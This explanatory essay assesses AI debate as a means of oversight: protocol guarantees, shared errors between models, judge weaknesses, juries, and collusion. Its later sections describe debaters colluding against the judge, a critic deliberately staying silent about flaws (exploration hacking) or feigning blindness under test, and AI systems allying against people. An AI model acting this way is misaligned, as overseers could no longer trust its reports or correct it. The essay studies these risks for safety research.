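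This explanation also fits a test in which GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model, one for the model's belief and one against it, without knowing which was which. It usually rated the argument against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that a model may produce more elaborate arguments when it defends a position it rejects, as people sometimes do when they lie. It is at least as plausible that the arguments against the model's belief lost because the judge disagreed with their conclusions.

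When the models could choose a side and read a description of a judge likely to disagree with them, they often switched to the judge's side, giving up the advantage of arguing for their own beliefs. This is a problem for open debate, in which the debater's choice is supposed to show which answer it thinks is right.

Speaking order also made the debaters unequal. When they took turns, the one who spoke second won clearly more than half the debates in all but one pairing. The second speaker could answer its opponent's latest argument and had the last word. Designers can remove this advantage by having both sides write at the same time.

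### An honest debater with less computing power

A liar may also have far more computing power than its opponent, but the right debate rules can make that power nearly useless. In the original theorem of Irving and colleagues, the honest debater might need an astronomical number of steps to find the winning argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives rules under which the honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computing, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

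One of its examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. A researcher writes a plan for finding the studies, leaving out those with clear flaws and combining the results of the rest. Suppose that carrying out the plan takes a million small steps. Some are calculations, and others are questions of judgment, such as whether a study has a clear flaw. If everybody would answer those questions in the same way, the debate is simple:

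1. The first debater carries out the plan and records the result of every step, ending with its answer.
2. The second debater also carries out the plan, then names a step that it claims the first got wrong.
3. The judge reads only that step and the earlier results on which it depends. If the step is right, the first debater wins. Otherwise, the second wins.

If the first debater gives a false answer, its record must contain at least one wrong step, because a record with every step right would end in the right answer. The liar can use its computing power to choose where to put the mistake, but the honest opponent will still find it by carrying out the plan once. If the second debater is the liar, the record has no wrong step to find, however long it searches. In both cases, the honest debater carries out about a million steps and the judge checks one.

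People often disagree about whether a study is flawed, so the full protocol uses probabilities. The first debater might state that three-quarters of people would call a study flawed. If the second debater accepts this figure, the two draw the answer at random, with a three-quarters chance of "flawed". To make the draw, each supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop any whole part. The result is random if either number is, so a dishonest debater cannot rig the draw. If the second debater disputes the figure, the draws stop and the judge asks many people the question to check the figure.

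Under these rules, an honest first debater with a true answer wins at least 60% of the time, whatever its opponent does. A dishonest first debater with a false answer wins at most 40% of the time against an honest opponent. Holding 101 debates and taking the majority verdict would make the result about 98% reliable.

The number of human judgments needed does not grow with the length of the plan, but it can be very large. It depends on a measure of sensitivity, *K*. If *K* is 1, changing people's probabilities by up to one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by no more than about one point. Even then, the published rules require about 20 million judgments to settle one dispute. A more careful proof could probably lower this figure, but the number of judgments also rises with the square of *K*. When small errors add up from step to step, *K* can be as large as the number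 of steps. For a plan with a million steps, the protocol saves work only if *K* is well below 1,000. Prover-estimator debate has a similar stability requirement.

The protocol also requires a record that people could check step by step if they had unlimited time, so it does not help when an assistant reaches a conclusion through an intuition it cannot break down. The honest debater has to be able to carry out every step and predict people's judgments very accurately, to within about a tenth of a percentage point when *K* is 1. It can have much less computing power than the liar, but it still needs the knowledge that the task requires.

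The protocol uses human judgment as its standard of truth. Its proof allows for random disagreement but does not address what happens when people consistently get some questions wrong. If most people overlook a certain kind of flaw, an honest debater has to predict that they will, and the debate will reproduce their mistake.

When the reviewer is judging a proof, the attacker has an easier task than the defender. If the defender has to write out every step of a flawed proof, even a much weaker attacker can work through the steps and find the bad one. An honest defender of a true theorem needs a proof, and the guarantee assumes that it already has one. The rules can't help a defender that is too weak to find one. They also don't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments in general, because they cover only computations that the honest debater can carry out itself.

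### What self-play makes equal

Developers usually handle unequal skill through self-play, which keeps the two debaters equally skilled after every round of training, so they differ only in the positions they argue.

Doubly-efficient debate gives a theoretical reason to expect self-play to favour the truth. Under its rules, the debater with the correct answer has a strategy that needs only limited computing power and earns a higher average reward than any strategy for the false answer can earn against an honest opponent. The paper proves that this strategy exists but reports no training experiment to test whether a model would learn it.

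Without such rules, the truth may be the harder side to argue. In the Monty Hall problem, for example, a contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door without the car and offers to let her switch to the remaining one. Switching wins two times in three. A debater defending the wrong answer only has to say that two doors are left, so the chances must be equal, which most people find convincing. If this simplicity gave the wrong side a 200-point advantage, the judge would choose the wrong answer in 76% of debates between two identical debaters.

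The honest debater could still win by listing the three places where the car might be and asking the judge to check each one, which would show that staying wins in one case and switching wins in two. Rules that require debaters to divide their claims into checkable parts can therefore make a true position easier to defend, which self-play alone cannot do. But some true conclusions can't be checked with a short list of cases. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that models may argue better for some positions than others, regardless of which positions are true, but they don't study this problem.

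Developers can test whether a debater won because of its skill or its position by having the debaters swap sides. If the same debater wins both times, it is probably more skilled. If the same answer wins both times, that answer is easier to defend before that judge. Swapping cannot show whether the answer won because it was true or because it sounded better. Researchers can check this on questions with known answers, but true positions may be harder to defend on questions that nobody can yet answer.

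Self-play makes the two sides equally strong only if they have the same job. A model may be better as a critic than as a defender, or the reverse. In Backdoor Code, greater general ability improved models' results more when they inserted flaws than when they looked for them, mainly because more capable models more often produced a hidden flaw that worked. In Mafia, greater ability improved their results more as villagers than as the hidden enemy. A model that trains as both critic and defender may therefore have an advantage in one role, and that advantage may change as the model improves.

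Pairing different models may reduce the blind spots that copies share, but it brings back the risk of unequal skill.

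## Shared mistakes and cooperation between the assistants

A critic rewarded for finding mistakes in a proof will report a false lemma only if it can tell that the lemma is false. If the critic and the defender both believe the lemma, neither disputes it, and the reviewer accepts it because they agree. She would see the same agreement if both assistants had noticed the flaw and kept quiet. Opposed rewards discourage that silence only as long as each assistant cares about winning, and they cannot help when both assistants make the same mistake.

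### What a second reader adds

Suppose that two assistants read a proof containing one error. The first misses it with probability *q*₁ and the second with probability *q*₂. The chance that both miss it is

*q*₁*q*₂ + *r*√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)*q*₂(1 − *q*₂)),

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. If *r* is 0, one assistant's miss says nothing about whether the other will miss the error too. If *r* is 1, they always miss the same errors. When each assistant misses 10% of errors, the formula gives these results:

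| Correlation *r* | Both miss the error | Second misses it if the first did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82% |

Adding more readers of the same kind may hardly help. For example, a correlation of 0.5 could arise because 5.3% of errors are invisible to every such reader, while each reader independently misses 5% of the rest. A third reader would lower the chance that everyone misses an error from 5.5% to about 5.3%, and further readers would make almost no difference. With three independent readers, the chance would be 0.1%.

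A critic that is a copy of the defender protects the judge better against lies than against honest mistakes. An honest defender would normally correct any error it noticed in its own proof, so the errors that remain are ones a copy may also miss. A dishonest defender may knowingly leave a flaw in, and the judge then depends on the critic to catch it. A copy is well placed to do this because it knows whatever the defender knows, although finding a hidden flaw can be harder than hiding one.

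### How often models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so researchers have to subtract the agreement expected by chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Suppose they are actually both right on 85.5% and both wrong on 5.5%, or 91% in total. A measure called error consistency divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For two equally accurate models, error consistency equals *r*.

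Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined error consistency in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version also uses the probability that each model gives to every possible answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Two models that are always wrong in different ways agree perfectly under error consistency, but on questions with four options they score −0.5 on the new measure, where independent models score 0. This matters for debate because two assistants that are wrong in different ways will at least disagree, which is a sign to the judge that something needs checking.

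Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of leading models became more similar as the models became more capable. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with a simpler measure. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace's with 349 models and Stanford's Helm with 71. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The last three rows below show how much each feature of a pair added to this rate in their statistical model.

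| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from random wrong answers | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average over all pairs | 42.3% | 60% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same basic architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than the developer to how often two models made the same mistakes. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects the two models. The mistakes of assistants from two companies may therefore be less independent than a judge expects.

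The trend could partly come from the questions that models still get wrong. As models improve, a growing share of these questions have an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, and models would give the same answer in both cases. Shared errors would then be less alarming as a sign of how models develop, but a judge still most needs a critic to expose tempting falsehoods.

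Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, looked for a cause of agreement between models other than shared facts. They gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was right, yet some pairs of models had a chance-adjusted agreement as high as 0.35. Shared knowledge cannot explain this, so the researchers attribute it to similar tendencies acquired in training. However, a meaningless choice is very different from a mathematical argument, so the experiment shows only that models can be alike in ways unrelated to what they know.

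In the main experiment, five open models each answered every yes/no question 25 times, and several ways of combining the 125 votes were not consistently more accurate than a single answer. Making the models' answers more random did not help much either, since a model's most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases. None of these models dates from 2026. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider yes/no questions the most favourable test for voting, but on such questions all the models that are wrong must give the same answer. When many answers are possible, the wrong votes can be split among them, so the correct answer can get the most votes even without a majority.

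This may partly explain why *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reached a more hopeful result. It reports that agreement among independently trained models can identify correct answers better than a process reward model, a model trained to score the individual steps of a solution. Its analysis implies that this depends on the models' errors being weakly correlated.

Other studies from 2026 mostly found strong correlations:

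- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models acting as judges, including leading commercial ones. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company.
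- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of judging model, called Jev. On 82 of 83 questions that Jev got confidently wrong, the middle verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.
- In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

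A study from the fact-checking company Lenz (Jordanova, 2026) gives some evidence on the other side. Five leading models rated 997 claims from the company's users on a five-point scale from true to false. They disagreed on 63% of the claims, usually by only one category. Models may differ more on everyday claims than on the questions in standard tests, which would leave more for an opponent to dispute, though disagreement alone does not show that any of the models was right.

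### What these results mean for critics

Nearly all these studies test whether two models give the same wrong answer or verdict. A critic instead checks the defender's solution, is rewarded for finding a fault, and can examine one step at a time. A model that would make the same mistake as the defender in a long calculation may easily detect it when checking line by line. But a fluent explanation may also lead the critic to accept something it would not have concluded on its own. The value of *r* for criticism could therefore be lower or higher than these figures suggest.

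*JuryProbe* (2026) comes closest to measuring shared mistakes. Panels of AI judges assessed claims without reference material, and some of the claims contained deliberate errors. On the two main groups of claims, the correlations between the judges' misses were 0.402 and 0.368. If two critics each missed 10% of errors and their misses had a correlation of 0.4, 4.6% of errors would get past both critics, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

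On a third group of claims, the correlation was lower, at 0.263, but the judges agreed on a false claim about 55 times as often as expected by chance. This happened on only 0.3% of the claims. When individual misses are rare, even a modest correlation makes joint misses many times more likely than they would be by chance. The judge should therefore care more about how many errors get through than about the size of this multiple.

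In *JuryProbe*, the researchers supplied the errors and did not reward the judges for finding them. It is harder to test whether a critic can catch a defender's own mistakes. These often come from beliefs that a similar critic shares, whereas neither assistant believed in a bug that someone else inserted into a program. A critic could therefore learn to find inserted errors very well and still overlook the mistakes it would have made itself. To measure *r* properly, researchers would have to collect defenders' natural mistakes on questions with known answers and record which critics miss each one.

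The Colombian study also shows why a debate could reach the right answer when a vote does not. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct models were often in the minority. In a debate, a single assistant can win by showing the judge why the popular answer is wrong. Some correct answers were probably lucky guesses that the model could not have defended, so 98.4% is a generous upper limit on how often debate could succeed. The judge also would not know in advance which model to choose as the opponent.

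### Equal copies or different models

Copies of the same model are equally skilled but share blind spots, while different models may differ in both skill and blind spots. A calculation with assumed figures shows how the effects of skill and blind spots can cancel out.

Suppose the defender overlooks 10% of its errors. If a copy of it acts as critic and also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.8, both miss 8.2% of the errors. If a weaker and less similar critic misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.1, both miss 4.4%. At that same correlation, the weaker critic would still leave fewer errors undetected than the copy even if it missed two-thirds of them.

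But the critic also has to convince the judge. In the earlier Elo example, where the truth was worth 200 points, a debater defending the truth won 76% of the time against an equal and 24% against an opponent 400 points stronger. The defender's copy catches 18% of the errors that the defender overlooked and wins the argument on 76% of those, so it convinces the judge to reject about 14% of the overlooked errors. A different critic that is 400 points weaker catches 56% but wins only 24% of the arguments, so its total is also about 14%. Better debate rules could help the weaker critic by making its valid objections easier to check.

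The judge can use more than one critic. A copy could look for lies and a different model for shared mistakes. If the different model's misses were unrelated to those of the two copies, only about 2.5% of errors would get past all three. But each extra critic would also add false objections for the judge to deal with.

There is only weak evidence that choosing assistants from different developers makes their errors independent, since several studies found that models from different companies err together almost as often as models from the same one. Developers can instead measure how much the models' errors overlap and choose a pair with little overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes a related method, CorrFilter, which gives less weight to agreement among judges whose errors correlate. Choosing a pair this way relies on past questions with known answers, and the models' errors may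 overlap more on questions that nobody can check.

Different training might help if it gives the critic abilities that the defender lacks. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models. The strong model improved more when the two differed more, which suggests that they had complementary knowledge. Differences between models can therefore be useful, but the study does not show that they would make one model a better critic of the other. Jev's errors show that even a different kind of model can fail in the same places.

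Giving the critic other information looks more promising, because it can then discover that its own belief is false. A critic that runs a program on many inputs may find that it crashes when it was expected to work. The reviewer's critic could use software to test a lemma on thousands of small cases, and one counterexample would refute it. *JuryProbe* is a method for deciding when a panel's agreement is risky enough that its claims should be checked against trusted references. The study of Colombian law likewise concludes that reliability has to come from better individual models or outside sources, since consensus did not provide it. This remedy helps little where no suitable test or source exists, as with a lemma about infinite objects that no finite set of cases can settle.

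### When both assistants know the judge's weakness

Two assistants that share no blind spots can still mislead the judge if both know which mistakes she makes. Suppose the judge believes that if the terms of an infinite sum shrink towards zero, the sum must be finite. This is false for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. When a debate depends on this belief, the assistant that relies on it wins, so training teaches both assistants to rely on it whenever it helps their side.

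An honest assistant might correct this mistake by showing that 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, that the next four terms also add up to more than 1/2, and that she can keep forming such groups forever. The dangerous errors are the ones a judge would still make after hearing the best explanation an honest assistant can give within the rules.

Even rare mistakes by the judge can do damage, because the assistants help choose which questions reach her. If she is wrong about 1% of small questions and an assistant can steer the debate to any of 100 unrelated ones, there is a 63% chance that she is wrong about at least one of them. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares finding such a question to finding a "bug" in the human judge, and asks whether debate would fail gradually or suddenly as judges depart from the ideal.

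UK AISI's safety case, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), therefore needs two limits on systematic error. People's judgments must be close enough to the truth, and the model that imitates those judgments must be close enough to what people would say. The sketch suggests giving judges better tools and finding the right number and type of judges, but leaves open how low the error has to be.

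An AI judge makes systematic errors of its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. In a debate between different models, the judge may therefore favour the one more similar to it. A debate between two copies of the same model would avoid this problem, but if both copies make the same mistake as the judge, neither will correct it.

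### Rules that allow for the judge's errors

Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 debate paper, proposed in 2025 that the rules should allow for mistakes whose location nobody knows. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions in some known distribution. One assistant defends a claim, and the other may overrule some of her answers:

1. Before the debate, the attacker commits to a rule that decides which of the judge's answers to reject.
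2. The developers test this rule on sample questions to make sure that it rejects no more than a fraction ε of them.
3. When the debate reaches a question that the rule rejects, the attacker gives whatever answer it likes. Otherwise, the judge's answer stands.

An attacker can use this power to correct the judge or, if it is dishonest, to spoil the case for a true claim. With perfect players, the defender therefore wins only if its argument would survive any set of wrong answers of the permitted size. This protects the judge against false conclusions, but it also makes the judge miss some true ones.

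The rejection rule would usually be too large to write down, so Irving suggests using a saved copy of the attacker instead. The developers ask this copy whether it would reject a question, then reset it before asking about the next one. The copy has to identify in advance which answers will need rejecting, which may be very hard.

Choosing the distribution is harder still. If it covers all the questions that people normally face, the questions in one debate may be such a tiny share that the attacker can reject every one of them. If it covers only the questions that arise in debates, the attacker can reject fewer of them. But trained debaters may ask people very strange questions, which makes it less safe to assume that people are rarely wrong. An argument as fragile as the reviewer's proof would do badly with either distribution.

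Nobody can measure ε directly on questions without known answers. Developers could estimate it by comparing ordinary judgments with those of larger expert teams given more time. They could also raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This second method would give as much protection as the task allows, but that may not be enough to make the system safe.

### Varied juries

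A jury is another possible defence. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that varied juries may reduce this risk. The argument is theoretical. A debater that knows one judge's weakness can exploit it, but against a jury it would have to find a weakness that most members share.

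Suppose a debater can choose from 100 tempting false steps, each of which independently misleads one person in five, and knows which steps would mislead which people. It will almost certainly find one that misleads a single judge. With so many options, it still has a 99.7% chance of finding one that misleads a majority of a five-person jury, but its chance falls to 3.6% with a jury of 25. A jury may therefore have to be much larger to withstand a debater that searches for weaknesses than to cancel out ordinary mistakes.

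A larger jury is more likely to be wrong when most people share the same error. If a false step misleads 60% of people, it will mislead the majority of a 25-person jury about 85% of the time. Copies of one AI model have the same problem in an extreme form. Varying the jurors helps only if they make different mistakes, and nobody has yet tested a varied jury against debaters trained to exploit it.

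### Cooperation against the judge

Two assistants with strictly opposed rewards cannot both gain by cooperating, because no agreement can raise their combined reward. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* points out that debaters gain a reason to collaborate once their rewards are no longer strictly opposed. In the protocol of Elasky and colleagues, for example, a critic that agrees with the defender wins or loses with it. Such a critic would gain by endorsing a wrong answer that the judge seems likely to accept.

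Strict opposition has a weakness when the two assistants share an aim outside the debate. One can lose on purpose without lowering their combined score, because the other gains whatever it gives up. Training should discourage this, since an attacker scores better when it mentions a flaw than when it stays silent, and the training algorithm reinforces the behavior that scores better. But the algorithm can only reinforce mentioning flaws if the attacker does so in some of its attempts, and the attacker could prevent this by deliberately staying silent in all of them, which is a form of exploration hacking. The pressure to mention flaws also ends when training stops.

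Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that people would not be safe merely because many equally powerful AI systems had different goals. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) explains that one of his concerns is that the systems would cooperate closely enough to act as one. Even if they kept one another in check, they could still treat people as an unchecked government might.

*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* describes two ways such systems might come to rely on each other. They could inspect each other's code to confirm that each will keep a bargain. Or, without communicating, an assistant could reason that an opponent that makes decisions the same way will reach the same conclusion, so if it stays silent about a flaw, its opponent will too. The post calls both ideas plausible but argues that AI systems with aims hostile to people could become allies without either.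 The second kind of reasoning would be especially easy for copies of the same assistant in a debate, because they do make decisions the same way.

Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, replied in 2022 that collusion among diverse systems is fragile, an argument he also makes in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Collusion becomes harder as the systems differ more in their abilities, knowledge, situations and roles, especially when some act as auditors or competitors. Adding more systems can make it harder still. Drexler thinks developers can easily create these conditions and have practical reasons to do so anyway.

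Suppose each system has a 20% chance of exposing a conspiracy. If they decide independently, a conspiracy of two survives 64% of the time and one of ten survives 11% of the time. If the systems are copies that always decide alike, a conspiracy survives 80% of the time, whatever its size. Correlation therefore weakens protection against collusion in the same way that it weakens protection against shared mistakes.

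Drexler's argument offers little reassurance about ordinary self-play debate, which has only two participants with the same abilities and knowledge. Although their roles are opposed, they meet repeatedly in training and can predict each other unusually well. A group of different critics, none of which knows who else will examine the proof, would fit his conditions much better. Even then, a critic has to gain from speaking up when the others stay silent, and its report has to contain something the judge can check. Yudkowsky's argument concerns systems far more capable than any in debate experiments, and it does not show at what level of ability such cooperation would begin.

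Suppose developers isolated a group of agents for a test, but the agents still found a way to exchange messages. If the agents were not rewarded for opposing one another, this would show that isolation can fail, but not that debaters would collude.

When two assistants both fail to mention a flaw, developers need to know whether the assistants missed it or kept quiet about it. The developers could show the flawed step to a copy of the critic outside the debate and reward the copy for classifying the step correctly. If the copy recognises flaws that the critic never mentions in debates, the critic is not simply missing them. But it may have kept quiet only because it expected the judge to reject the objection, so the developers would also have to test the critic with a judge known to accept valid objections. A critic that recognised the test could still pretend not to see the flaw.
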